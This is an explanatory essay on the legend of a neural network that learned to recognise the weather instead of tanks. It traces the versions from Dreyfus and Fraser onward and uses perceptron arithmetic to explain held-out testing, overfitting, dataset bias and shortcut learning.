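# The tank classifier that supposedly learned the weather

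## The story and the terms it uses

The tank story is a cautionary tale that teachers and writers on machine learning have told since at least the early 1990s. An army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find tanks in photographs. It does very well, but then someone discovers it has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The tale is so familiar that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists "the tank legend" among the older names for the kind of failure it studies. Nobody has found a report by anyone who took part in the experiment.

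Neil Fraser's *Neural Network Follies* (1998) tells the story in what has become its usual form. In the 1980s the Pentagon wants to fit its tanks with cameras and computers that will warn the crew of threats, such as an enemy tank behind a tree. A research team takes 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees with no tanks. It locks half of each group in a vault and scans the other half into a mainframe to train a neural network. The network labels each photograph tank or no tank, and its settings change whenever it is wrong. In time it gets all 100 right. The scientists worry that it has merely memorised the pictures, so they test it on the 100 in the vault, and it gets all of those right too. The Pentagon, still a little suspicious, commissions a fresh set, half with tanks and half without, and the network's answers are random. Eventually someone notices that the team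 took all its original tank pictures on a cloudy day and all its empty ones on a sunny day, so the network had sorted the photographs by the colour of the sky.

Fraser adds that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay on the risks of artificial intelligence, uses the same numbers of photographs and admits that he never tracked down an original source. *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) presents the experiment as fact. It repeats one of Fraser's sentences word for word but reverses the weather, so that the tanks are in sunshine. Henderson and Rothe (2017), in *Picasso*, a paper on software that displays which parts of an image a network relies on, borrow Yudkowsky's wording and warn that the tale may be apocryphal. Neither of the two later papers adds a first-hand account.

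The story lacks a primary report, meaning an account by someone who built, tested or paid for the system, or a document from the project itself. Examples would be a contract report, a test log, the photographs with their dates, or a memoir by one of the engineers. Even an eminent lecturer cannot supply a primary report if they only heard the story from another lecturer. Someone who attended a talk about the system cannot supply one either. They can testify to what the speaker showed, but not to what the network had learned, unless somebody checked and passed on the result.

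The essayist Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which describes a search for a primary report by several people over more than half a decade. They found only secondary sources citing each other. Jeff Kaufman also searched, and in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) he thought it pretty likely that somebody had made the story up to illustrate a common mistake. These failed searches don't prove that the story was invented, since armies classify reports and small projects leave few records.

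### How a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a program or machine that assigns each item it receives to one of a few classes, here "tank" and "no tank". Its makers collect examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and let a procedure adjust the classifier until its answers agree with the labels. They do not write down what a tank looks like. These labelled examples are its training set. The classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, each recording how light one point of the image is.

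The 1992 text that fixed the tale in print sets it in the early days of the perceptron, a trainable classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht describe the machine in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). It had 400 photosensors, read an image of 20 by 20 points and sorted it into one of two classes. Its rule is short. Call the input numbers x₁ to xₙ. The perceptron stores an adjustable number, a weight, for each of them: w₁ to wₙ. It multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold θ:

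w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Otherwise it answers no. A positive weight makes a light patch at that point count towards "tank", a negative weight makes it count against, and a weight of zero makes the point irrelevant. (Rosenblatt's hardware was a little more complicated. The inputs to the sum came from 512 intermediate units with random connections to the photosensors, and electric motors turned the adjustable resistors that stored the weights.)

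The weights change only after mistakes. If the perceptron misses a tank, the procedure adds each input to the corresponding weight, and if it answers "tank" to a picture of an empty wood, the procedure subtracts each input. Suppose a picture of a tank gives the inputs 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0, and the weights are −1, 0 and 1. The sum is −2, so the perceptron wrongly answers no. Adding the inputs changes the weights to 1, 1 and 1, which raises the sum for the same picture by 5 (2² + 1² + 0²) to 3. Every correction moves the sum in the right direction by the total of the squared inputs, and the weights on the strongest inputs change most. The threshold can be adjusted in the same way by treating it as the weight on an extra input that never varies. Fraser describes the network as changing its weights "randomly" after an error, but a perceptron does not learn that way.

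A correction that helps with one photograph may spoil the answer to another, so the procedure goes through the training set repeatedly. A theorem from the 1960s, which Hardt and Recht set out, shows that if any set of weights sorts the whole training set correctly, the perceptron will reach such a set after a limited number of mistakes. Many different sets of weights may sort the same photographs correctly, and the basic procedure stops at the first one it reaches, which may not be the one its makers intended. The labels give only a yes or no for each photograph, without the reason.

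### What the photographs in the vault could prove

A perfect score on the training set proves very little, because a list of the 100 photographs with their labels would also score 100 out of 100. The vault in the story allows a held-out test, in which the makers keep some examples from the same collection out of training and use them only to check the finished classifier. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls this kind of split an old practice, and it remains a basic tool. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, still start by requiring that the data for the final check play no part in fitting or choosing the model.

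The vault test in the story is strong evidence that the network found a real difference between the two groups of pictures, but it doesn't show which difference. A network that had only memorised its 100 training photographs would have to guess at the other 100, and the chance of guessing 100 yes-or-no answers correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

The theory has the same limit. Hardt and Recht report a second early result about the perceptron, that one that fits its training data will also do well on new examples, provided that they come from the same distribution (the same process produced them). The photographs in the vault meet that condition because they came from the same two outings as the training set, but the Pentagon's new photographs do not.

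Baygin and colleagues argue that the sample size depends on what will be new when the classifier is used. In their example, 600 short segments of brain recordings come from 30 people, so the sample size for a claim about new people is 30, not 600. The same reasoning applies to the tank photographs. The network has to work on new days, and Fraser's 200 photographs come from two days, one for each answer, so the sample size is two. No division of the photographs could have exposed the problem, because holding out a day would have meant holding out every photograph of tanks or every photograph of empty woods, leaving only one kind to train on.

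### Overfitting, dataset bias and shortcuts

Branwen points out that people who retell the story sometimes confuse two different faults that can make a classifier fail on new pictures.

Overfitting means fitting accidental details of individual training examples. For example, if one tank photograph has a scratch in the corner and another has an oddly forked branch, an overfitted classifier relies on the scratch and the branch. The photographs in the vault have different scratches and branches, so the classifier fails the held-out test.

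Dataset bias is an accidental link between a cue and the label that runs through the whole collection. The cue is whatever feature the network uses in place of the tank, such as the weather in Fraser's version, or shadows, trees or the brightness of the film in others. Since the photographs in the vault contain the same link, the classifier passes the held-out test, and the problem appears only with pictures from somewhere else. A shortcut is a rule that works on a biased dataset but is not the rule the classifier's makers wanted. The bias is in the photographs, and a classifier trained on them may or may not learn the shortcut.

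Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing. It had used position to classify the pictures, where a person would have used shape. Either rule would have passed the first test, as would counting white points, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Scores on pictures with the original arrangement can't show which of these rules a network uses.

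For the tank photographs the possibilities look like this:

| What the network has learned | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | New photographs, weather unrelated to tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual pictures (overfitting) | all right | about half right | about half right |
| The weather (a shortcut) | all right | all right | about half right |
| Tanks | all right | all right | all right |

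In Fraser's plot, the network succeeds on the vault photographs and fails at the Pentagon, which matches only the second row. The same comparison can expose inconsistencies in other versions. For example, a version contradicts itself if the network fails on held-out photographs from the same two days and the explanation is that it had learned the weather. A network that had learned the weather would have classified those photographs correctly.

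The heading of the last column includes a condition that most people leave out when they tell the story. A network that classifies by weather is right exactly when a new photograph repeats the old pairing of tanks with cloud or empty woods with sun. If tanks appear equally often in both kinds of weather, the network is right half the time and its mistakes look random. If the Pentagon had taken all its new pictures in the same weather, the network would have given the same answer for every picture. It would still have scored half, since half the pictures had tanks in them, but the identical answers would have been an obvious clue to the problem. Fraser's "completely random" results, and the long puzzlement afterwards, make sense only if the second set of photographs mixed the weather.

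The usual version of the story is coherent, but that doesn't show that it happened. Confirming that it did would take a primary report. Who first told the story is a separate question, because a story can have an identifiable first teller and no event behind it, or describe a real event whose witnesses never wrote anything down. The evidence for who told it first is dated versions and personal recollections.

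Whether the story could have happened depends on the machine as well as the photographs. In the stars-and-moons demonstration, the network that confused shape with position was one whose first-layer units each received the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point of the image, could not have taken that shortcut. Arithmetic can settle whether a perceptron can sort photographs by brightness alone, but whether any actual machine of the 1960s could have done so also depends on how its builders processed the photographs before the classifier received them.

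## The Dreyfus version of 1991 and 1992

The earliest known printed version is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), a paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. Hubert had argued since 1965 that programmers would never produce general intelligence by giving computers facts and rules. By 1992 he thought events had proved him right, and the brothers had turned to the main rival approach, connectionism, which tries to get intelligent behaviour from neural networks that learn from examples. They tell the tank story as a warning to connectionists.

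In their version, the army decides in the early days of the perceptron to train a network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Someone photographs a wood with no tanks in it, and then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network learns to tell the two sets apart, including pictures from each set that were not used in training. As a further check, the researchers take more pictures in the same wood, and the network cannot tell which of them contain tanks. Eventually someone notices that the training pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows instead of tanks.

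The Dreyfus brothers' version has the same plot as Fraser's of 1998 but far fewer details. It does not mention the Pentagon, a vault or the number of photographs, and it names no laboratory or place. The only date it gives is the perceptron's early days, which would mean the late 1950s or the 1960s. It also differs from Fraser's version in that the tanks are in sunshine instead of under cloud, and the cue is shadows instead of the colour of the sky.

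This bare version of the story is as coherent as Fraser's. Photographing the same wood for both sets was good practice, because it kept the network from telling the sets apart by location. The brothers don't mention the weather on the day of the final pictures, but their version, unlike Fraser's, doesn't require it to have been mixed. They report only that the network failed to separate tanks from trees, and a shadow detector would also have failed to do that in steady sun or steady cloud.

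### The book and the missing word

Hubert Dreyfus told the story again in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. The wording is nearly identical, but the book omits "the legend of" from the brothers' phrase "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", so someone who read only the book would have no reason to think the experiment was in doubt. In *Detecting Tanks*, Kaufman notes the omission and also that neither text cites a source.

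The book is more cautious than the paper in one place, adding "apparently" to the claim that the network had learned to recognise shadows. It also says the tank pictures were taken "on a later day", which a reader of the paper has to infer from the weather.

The word "legend" appears in the paper but not in the book, which probably doesn't mean much. Both texts appeared in 1992, and Dreyfus may have cut the word from the book or the brothers may have added it to the paper. The difference would matter if Dreyfus had found a report of the experiment in the meantime, but he would surely have cited it. He gives no source for the tank story, though he gives a note for a joke by Jorge Luis Borges on the next page.

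Dreyfus seems to have picked the story up late. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* records that the 1972 edition of his book does not include it, although that edition does discuss early work on pattern recognition. Better evidence comes from *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay that Dreyfus and Dreyfus published in 1988. Its closing pages contain the argument that surrounds the tank story in both 1992 texts, in almost the same words, but without the story. So the argument came first, and Dreyfus added the story later as an illustration. He may have already known it and not thought of using it, but he more likely heard it after writing the essay.

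### The television programme

The story had already been on television by the end of 1991. *The Machine That Changed the World* was a five-part history of computers by the Boston station WGBH and the BBC. Virginia Tech's outline of the series lists "Selective training - tank recognition failure" in the fourth episode, "The Thinking Machine", which was about artificial intelligence. The entry comes just before NETtalk, a network that learned to read text aloud.

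Branwen found the story about 34 minutes into a German version of the episode and takes it as a sign that Dreyfus was already telling it in 1990 or 1991. That is a reasonable guess, because the producers interviewed Dreyfus for the episode, and work on the series had begun by 21 May 1990, the date of GBH's *Interview with Ted Nelson* (1990). But they also interviewed Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who later told a tank story of his own.

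*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* dates the broadcast to 8 November 1991, which is probably a month too early. According to a listing for the series under its British title, *The Dream Machine*, BBC Two showed it from 17 November to 15 December. The LEO Computers Society, which keeps the history of an early British computer featured in the series, says it aired on Sunday evenings. That period has five Sundays, one for each episode, and the fourth is 8 December. Watchmode gives the same date for the episode, *The Thinking Machine*. The broadcast is still the earliest telling with a firm date.

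It may also explain a puzzling reference in a 1994 tutorial by Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell on using neural networks to analyse chemical measurements. Branwen quotes their warning about badly chosen training sets. They recall that the BBC's science series *Horizon* had discussed "some time ago" a network that was supposed to distinguish tanks from trees. The tanks were in sunshine, the empty scenes were overcast, and the network had learned "simply to recognise the weather".

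The three chemists were probably thinking of *The Dream Machine*. The broadcaster, the rough date and the pairing of tanks with sunshine all fit, and a few years later they could easily have misremembered a BBC science documentary as *Horizon*. *The Thinking machine*, a catalogue entry from the Australian museum ACMI, lists the episode under *The Dream Machine* and does not mention *Horizon*. A *Horizon* programme featuring tanks would overturn this explanation, but Branwen's collection doesn't include one. If this explanation is right, the chemists' version doesn't independently support the story, because it goes back to the same broadcast.

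### A question in 1994 and some older memories

On 12 September 1994, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira recounted the story in the RISKS digest, an online forum about the dangers of computers, during a discussion of how far people can trust decisions by neural networks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the version he had heard, in which an American defence contractor trains a network that finds even camouflaged tanks in vegetation. The client then supplies new images, and the network does no better than chance. The tank pictures in the original training and test sets turn out to have had a very different average brightness from the others. Pereira called the story "possibly apocryphal" and asked whether anyone knew if it was true or just "urban folklore".

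Pereira probably did not get the story from the Dreyfuses, since he has a contractor in place of the army and mentions neither weather nor shadows. At least two forms of the story therefore seem to have been circulating within three years of the broadcast. Branwen quotes no reply to Pereira's question. The readers of RISKS were the right people to ask, but a lack of answers in one forum is weak evidence against the story, particularly when the military work would have been about thirty years old if the Dreyfuses had the period right.

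A few people remember hearing the story before 1991. One anonymous reader told Branwen of hearing it in 1990 from a lecturer, "almost certainly" Libor Spacek, on a master's course in "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems". The lecturer used it to make a point about context, saying that because he came from Czechoslovakia he expected to see tanks on a motorway, while most British people didn't. The same reader remembers reading, but not where, about a project to tell American, European and Russian tanks apart, in which the system had learned to find trees because the Russian tanks were in forests and the American ones on open ground. Chris Brew wrote in 2017 that he had heard the story in 1984, "with pigeons instead of neural nets".

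The 1990 memory is the more reliable of the two, because most people know when they took their master's degree, and the reader would not have got the detail about the motorway from a later version. But the reader was unsure of the lecturer's name. Brew gave a date 33 years afterwards, and there is nothing written at the time to check it against. Someone who has heard a story several times can easily attach the details of one telling to the date of another.

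In the comments under Kaufman's post *Detecting Tanks*, one reader wrote that their doctoral supervisor had told the story and "sounded like he had some more direct knowledge". Another reader asked for a place and a date, but nobody answered.

Even an accurate memory of a lecture in 1984 or 1990 would prove only that people were telling the story by then. The Dreyfus brothers' wording is better evidence of that, since they already called it a legend in 1992. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, later traced the story to a meeting in the early 1960s, which would make it older.

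### What the brothers used the story to prove

A network is useful only if it generalizes, meaning that it gives the right output for inputs outside its training set too. Its designers want it to treat new inputs the way it treats training inputs of the same type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus ask what counts as the same type. The designers have a definition in mind, but the network receives only examples, and any limited set of examples fits many definitions.

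They compare this with intelligence test questions that ask for the next item in a sequence. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16, if the rule is to double, or 14, if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. Examiners can mark one answer as correct only because most people share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network may not share it. The brothers argue that when a network gives an unexpected answer, we can equally well say that it has failed to generalize or that it was using a different definition all along. Hubert Dreyfus adds in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that detecting shadows is "just as legitimate as detecting tanks".

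This half of the argument is right, and a very small perceptron is enough to show it. Suppose that each photograph comes down to two numbers. The first is 1 in sunshine and 0 under cloud, and the second is 1 if the outline of a tank is present and 0 if not. The threshold is ½. Here are the answers that three different pairs of weights would give:

| Photograph | Inputs | Weights 1, 0 (weather) | Weights 0, 1 (tanks) | Weights 1, 1 (both) |
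|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in sunshine | 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Empty wood under cloud | 0, 0 | no | no | no |
| Empty wood in sunshine | 1, 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Tank under cloud | 0, 1 | no | yes | yes |

The army's training set contained only the first two kinds of photograph, and all three perceptrons classify those correctly. They classify the other two kinds differently, but the training set gives no basis for choosing between them. If the weights start at 0, the learning procedure sets both to 1 with its first correction and then stops, because it makes no more mistakes. The resulting perceptron labels every photograph "tank" except those of an empty wood under cloud.

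The brothers also make the stronger claim that networks with the same training cases can end up "differing completely in their responses to new inputs". The tank story does not support that, because its network did well on the held-out pictures, as would all three perceptrons in the table. The examples left a network's answers undetermined only for combinations of tank and weather that the army had never photographed.

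The brothers then argue that people generalize alike because they are built and brought up alike, so a network will find the same generalizations appropriate only if it matches the human brain in "size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization". In their 1988 essay they had required even more, including human needs and emotions and a body that can be injured. Hubert Dreyfus makes a milder claim in his book, that a network must share our common sense, but two pages later he adds that it must "perhaps" also match the brain's size and architecture.

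### Whether more photographs would have been enough

The conclusion about the brain does not follow from the story, because better photographs would have fixed the fault without making the perceptron any more like a human brain. If the army had also photographed the empty wood in sunshine, the perceptron with weights 1 and 1 would have classified that picture as "tank". The procedure would then have subtracted the inputs, 1 and 0, from the weights, leaving 0 and 1. With those weights, the perceptron sorts all four kinds of photograph correctly, including tanks under cloud, which were not among its training examples.

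This example simplifies the problem because one of its two inputs already represents a tank. A real photograph contains only points of light and dark, and a simple machine might never find a tank among them. But such a machine would also have failed on the mixed training set, where the weather was no help, and the researchers would have known immediately that it could not detect tanks.

Dreyfus accepts that a person can correct a network by giving it new cases, but argues that the person who decides which cases are good examples is then "furnishing the intelligence". His argument has some merit, because somebody has to suspect that sunshine matters before deliberately adding sunny pictures of the empty wood. Even after that correction, the season, the time of day or the film may mislead the network in the same way.

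Researchers can, however, protect themselves against accidents they haven't thought of. They could toss a coin every morning to decide whether tanks go into the wood that day. Over 20 days, the chance that the tanks are there on every sunny day and no cloudy day, or the reverse, is 2 in 2²⁰, or about one in half a million. The same figure holds for any other feature of the day that has two values, including features nobody has listed. With enough features, one will match by luck, but using more days makes that less likely. The method requires some intelligence from the experimenter, but the network doesn't have to be any more like a brain.

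The coin would not help with things that tanks bring with them, such as tracks in the mud. A network that had learned to find tracks would pass every test in that wood and then miss a tank on a road. More photographs, of tanks on roads and of tracks without tanks, would also fix this, but only after somebody had decided that tracks alone should not count, although for some military purposes they should. The Dreyfuses are right that people have to make that decision.

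Their claim is also more plausible for a machine that has to cope with everyday life, where nobody can photograph every situation in advance. Some designers tried to solve this by building networks that could learn only certain kinds of rule. Dreyfus objected that such a network has only the intelligence its designer built in for one context and would lack the common sense to adapt to others. But the brothers accepted that networks might become expert in isolated domains such as chess. Finding tanks in a wood is surely an isolated domain too, so it is a poor example for a conclusion about human upbringing.

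In 1992 Dreyfus thought it likely that connectionism was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that neural networks have since come to dominate image processing. They did so without bodies or a human upbringing. They still learn from human judgement, because people choose the labels, but they did not have to be copies of a brain to do so.

Even a human brain might not have been enough. If people were shown the two sets of pictures and told only that one set was "yes" and the other "no", many would say the difference was the tanks, because they know why an army takes photographs. The Dreyfuses could fairly count that knowledge as socialization. Others would say the difference was the sunshine, which would fit the pictures equally well.

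## How the details changed in retelling

In 1992 the Dreyfus brothers told the story without naming a laboratory or a place, or saying how many photographs there were. Later tellers added these details, but seldom the same ones. Branwen's collection, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, quotes enough of their versions at length to compare them detail by detail.

Several versions come from textbooks and introductions. Andrew Ilachinski tells the story in *Cellular Automata* (2001), Null and Lobur in *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture* (2003), Gordon Rugg in *Using Statistics* (2007) and Blay Whitby in *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* (2012). A lecturer at Rice University used it in an introductory computing course in March 2002. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles put it in *Computing the Human* (2006), an essay that discusses machines that form their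 own categories. A Reddit user called mantrap2 offered a memory of the 1980s in June 2015, and in October 2017 *The New York Times* reported a version from Tomaso Poggio, the director of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. The newest is by Tollervey (2025), in *Simple Artificial Neural Networks*, the documentation for a small teaching program, where it introduces an exercise called *Tanks A Lot!*

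Here they are beside Fraser's version and the project that Branwen's anonymous reader remembered reading about as a student in 1990:

| Version | When it is set | What the network had to tell apart | Photographs | Cue | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1990 (recalled later) | not given | American, European and Russian tanks | not given | forest or open ground | not explained |
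| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | tanks behind trees; trees alone | 200 | colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | the Pentagon's new photographs |
| Ilachinski, 2001 | "recently" | tanks or no tanks, in varied terrain | not given | "time of day" (tanks in poor light) | other photographs |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Gulf War of 1991 | friendly and enemy tanks | not given | photo quality and sky | robot tanks fired at everything or nothing |
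| Null and Lobur, 2003 | not given | tanks behind trees and bushes; empty landscape | 200 | colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | more photographs, because the Pentagon was suspicious |
| Hayles, 2006 | not given | real tanks and plywood cut-outs | not given | clouds (which set had them is not given) | a third set, with both kinds in one landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | Cold War, by implication | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | not given | weather (NATO tanks in sun) | a failed demonstration to the military |
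| Whitby, 2012 | not given | tanks on a range; the empty range | not given | angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | the answer "tank" when no tank was visible |
| mantrap2, 2015 | 1980s | tanks, as targets for missiles | not given | trees | tests in other terrain |
| Poggio, 2017 | not given | American and Russian tanks | not given | brightness (American tanks in sun) | not explained |
| Tollervey, 2025 | Reagan years | American and Soviet tanks | not given | weather (Soviet tanks in sun) | a simulated battlefield |

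The date tends to change with the teller. The Dreyfus version is set in the early days of the perceptron, Fraser's in the decade before he wrote, and the Rice lecturer's during the most recent big war. Ilachinski dates the story "recently" and describes a network trained by backpropagation, a method for adjusting networks of several layers that became common only in the 1980s, so his machine cannot be the early perceptron. The consequences also grow. In Rugg's version the military immediately abandons the whole scheme, and in Tollervey's the fiasco is followed by the "AI winter", when funding for the entire field dried up.

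### The 200 photographs

Only Fraser's version and Null and Lobur's give a number of photographs, and they give the same one. In both, the researchers keep back 50 photographs of each kind (Fraser puts them in a vault, and Null and Lobur call them "secret"), the Pentagon is suspicious and the results are random. Both close the story with the same joke, that the military (in Fraser) is "the proud owner" of a multi-million dollar computer that can tell whether it is sunny, or that the government (in Null and Lobur) is "the proud owner" of a very expensive network that can do the same. Both then warn that nobody can understand a network above a certain size, which Fraser puts at a few dozen neurons and Null and Lobur at 10 to 20.

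Null and Lobur's account shares too many details with Fraser's to have been written independently, so they almost certainly worked from his page or a very similar text. They left out his remark that the story might be apocryphal and wrote instead that the US military had carried out a project "exactly like the one we just described".

Just before telling the story, one account describes a different network, which has one output for every point of the image and has to mark the points that belong to a tank. The network in the story gives one answer for each photograph. A network that had learned only the colour of the sky could never have marked the right points, so the first design would have exposed the mistake before any photographs reached the Pentagon.

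Other retellings kept the numbers but dropped different parts of the story. A blog post, *What exactly do Artificial Neural Networks learn?* (2014), keeps the 1980s, the Pentagon, the two sets of 100 photographs and Fraser's phrase "perfect illustration", but changes the trees to fields and has the network train on all 200 photographs. Yudkowsky's version, which *Picasso* copied, leaves out the vault.

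James Bridle's *New Dark Age* (2018), a book about technology and knowledge, has the same 200 photographs and calls the tale "probably apocryphal". Bridle's publisher, Verso Books, promoted a later edition with *New Dark Age: Letter From The Editor*, which changes the 200 to "thousands of images" and presents the US military's experiment as fact. The editor also added that the photographs showed tanks and trees from every angle, "day and night". This detail undermines the story, because if the army had photographed both kinds of scene in every light, sunshine would not have separated them.

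All these versions together count as one piece of evidence. Fraser's is the oldest of them in Branwen's collection, and he cites no source for the number or any other detail.

### Which photographs were sunny

The weather also looks useful for tracing which versions came from which. Before 1998, every version in Branwen's collection that gives the weather has the tanks in sunshine: the Dreyfus texts, the chemists' account of the BBC programme, and Dhar and Stein's *Intelligent Decision Support Methods* (1997). Fraser is the first to put the tanks under cloud. Cloudy tanks later appear in Null and Lobur, in Yudkowsky, and in the trade press, where Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) has tanks under a cloudy sky and empty scenes under a bright blue one. The sunny versions might therefore come from Dreyfus and the cloudy ones from Fraser.

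*The Future of Neural Networks* shows why that doesn't work, because it describes the tanks as photographed on sunny days but cites Fraser's page as the source of the example. The writers may have combined Fraser's text with a version in the Dreyfus line that they had heard elsewhere, or they may just have reversed the weather by mistake. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman also reversed it in a post for the company Aligned AI. They quoted Fraser by name but described tanks on sunny days and forests on overcast ones, then collected real photographs to match, so the reversed version now exists as a dataset.

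A detail with only two possible values is poor evidence that two versions of the story are related. A teller who misremembers it will match the opposing versions by accident, and two tellers who both guess will agree half the time. A match on the number 200 or on the "proud owner" joke is much stronger evidence.

Bridle's version is a clearer case of mixing, because it combines three details that rarely appear together. It has 200 photographs, with half held back, as in Fraser's version. The tanks stand under clear blue skies, as in Dreyfus's. The army then takes the tanks away and photographs the empty forest the same afternoon, after the sky has clouded over, which resembles the versions about the time of day.

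In versions where the network has to distinguish one side's tanks from the other's, the Western tanks are usually the ones photographed in sunshine. Rugg and Poggio tell it this way, as does a weblog post, USS Clueless' *Stardate 20011113.1448* (November 2001), in which the photographs come from aerial reconnaissance and the network learns that NATO tanks have shadows. This is perhaps the version most people would expect, since an army can choose a sunny day to photograph its own tanks. But Franklin and Crochat, in a 2000 programming tutorial, put the Soviet tanks in bright sun and the American ones under cloud, as does Tollervey.

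### Forests, mornings and spy photographs

Two of the versions don't involve weather. In one, which Branwen's reader remembered, the project was funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The reader thought the story came from a journal article or a textbook read during the 1990 course. If someone found that text, it would be the oldest known printed version, and it might describe a real project.

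In the other account, by Mantrap2, the US Army was testing image recognition for missile seekers, the parts that guide a missile to its target. It got excellent results with NATO tanks in northern Germany, but "shockingly bad" results elsewhere. Other vehicles in the same German forests scored nearly as high as the tanks, while tanks on desert ranges did not register at all, so the system must have been responding mostly to the trees.

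The investigation in mantrap2's account is the best in any version, because it tests the forest without the tanks and the tanks without the forest, which separates the effects of the two. The account also reads more like an engineer's memory than the other versions do. But mantrap2 names no missile, contractor or report, doesn't claim to have been there, credits the discovery to "a sceptic somewhere", and doesn't mention a neural network. The account may well be a memory of a real trial unrelated to the tale.

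The army's mistake is easier to excuse in the versions about the time of day. In Whitby's, soldiers drive tanks around a range in the morning, and the photographer returns after lunch to take the empty range from the same angles. This careful method leaves the shadows as the obvious difference. Miller (2005), in *Those Silly AI programs*, a message to a robotics forum, has the tanks in the morning and cars and other vehicles in the afternoon, with the colour of the sky as the cue. Ilachinski also gives the time of day as the explanation, but his evidence doesn't fit it, because his tanks appear under heavy cloud, in shadow or with no sun at all, which could happen at any hour.

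In Whitby's version, unlike all the others, a correct answer exposes the problem. The network labels a photograph "tank" when the tank is completely hidden behind a sand dune. The younger researchers think of the Nobel Prize, and the older ones suspect a fault. The older ones are right, since the network must have used something other than the tank itself. Tracks or dust would explain that one photograph just as well as shadows would.

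In the Rice lecture, the two sets of photographs differ in almost everything. The friendly tanks appear in what the lecturer called "glamour-shot type photos", with an immaculate blue sky, and the enemy tanks in blurred spy photographs. Rugg's sets differ nearly as much, with NATO tanks in sunny Arizona and Warsaw Pact tanks on the steppes in winter. Sand, vegetation and the colour of the ground would each distinguish those two sets. Rugg's researchers conclude that the classifier had learned the weather, but nothing in the story rules out these other differences.

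### Which fault each version describes

Most of the versions describe dataset bias. In those by Fraser, Null and Lobur, Rugg, and Tollervey, the network succeeds on photographs it has not seen before and fails on material from elsewhere. Hayles, the Rice lecturer, and mantrap2 mention no held-out test, but their systems fail only after the conditions change, which also suggests dataset bias. Whitby describes a network that has learned a shortcut but does not describe it failing.

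Ilachinski describes a network that behaves as if it had overfitted, but he attributes the failure to dataset bias. His network learns every image in the database and then does no better than chance on images outside it, as a network that had memorised its examples would. He blames the database, which he says consisted "mostly" of images with tanks in poor light. If there were exceptions, a network that relied only on the light would have got them wrong, so one that learned every image must have memorised at least some of them. A real network could easily use the light and memorise the exceptions, but Ilachinski doesn't mention this.

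The 2014 post leaves out the vault, and its network trains on all 200 photographs. The network then fails to recognise tanks, which memorisation would explain just as well as clouds. In the USS Clueless version, the network fails on "test pictures" whose source isn't given. If they came from the same two days as the training pictures, shadows can't explain the failure. Poggio and the 1990 student leave out the failure, so their versions don't explain how anyone discovered the cue. None of the full texts in Branwen's collection gives memorisation as the cause, which isn't surprising, because it would make a much duller story.

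The pattern of errors is another check on each version, because a network that relies on the weather should give the same answer for every tank under the same sky. The Rice lecturer's version fits this, since his robot tanks do nothing on a bright day and start "firing like crazy" on a hazy one. Tollervey's network confuses friend with foe in both directions and mistakes trees and wildlife for the enemy, when it should have called everything Soviet on a sunny day and American on a dull one. Changeable weather could explain the mixed errors, but he doesn't mention any.

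Hardly anyone in these stories tests the explanation. Someone notices the weather in the photographs and stops there. Even if the failure happened, that would show only that the weather could have been the cue. Mantrap2's sceptic does better, and in the USS Clueless version somebody analyses the network itself. Berganzo-Besga, Orengo and colleagues (2025) show how simple a test can be in *Deep learning black box and pattern recognition analysis using Guided Grad-CAM*, a paper about identifying plant remains. They cite the tank story as an urban legend and re-create it with a cat photographed only indoors and a dog photographed only outdoors. Their network scored 100% on the held-out pictures, but when they then tested it with the backgrounds swapped, it called the dog indoors a cat and the cat on grass a dog.

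### What the disagreements can prove

Branwen lists about a dozen questions on which the versions conflict, including whether the classifier was a neural network at all, and treats the conflict as a mark of an urban legend. The conflict does show that tellers freely invent or misremember details. Depending on the version, the second set of photos showed empty woods, plywood cut-outs or Russian tanks, so if there was only one experiment, most tellers are wrong about that set. But the experiment could have happened even if every teller got details wrong.

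In a few cases the source survives, and a single retelling changed the facts. *The Future of Neural Networks* reversed the weather in Fraser's account, and Verso increased the number of photographs in Bridle's. Branwen gives the example of a real experiment from 2016, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would spot the fault. The following year a writer named Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this as a network's mistake. After thirty years of retelling, a true story would therefore be about as garbled as an invented one, so the contradictions alone are little evidence of whether this one is true.

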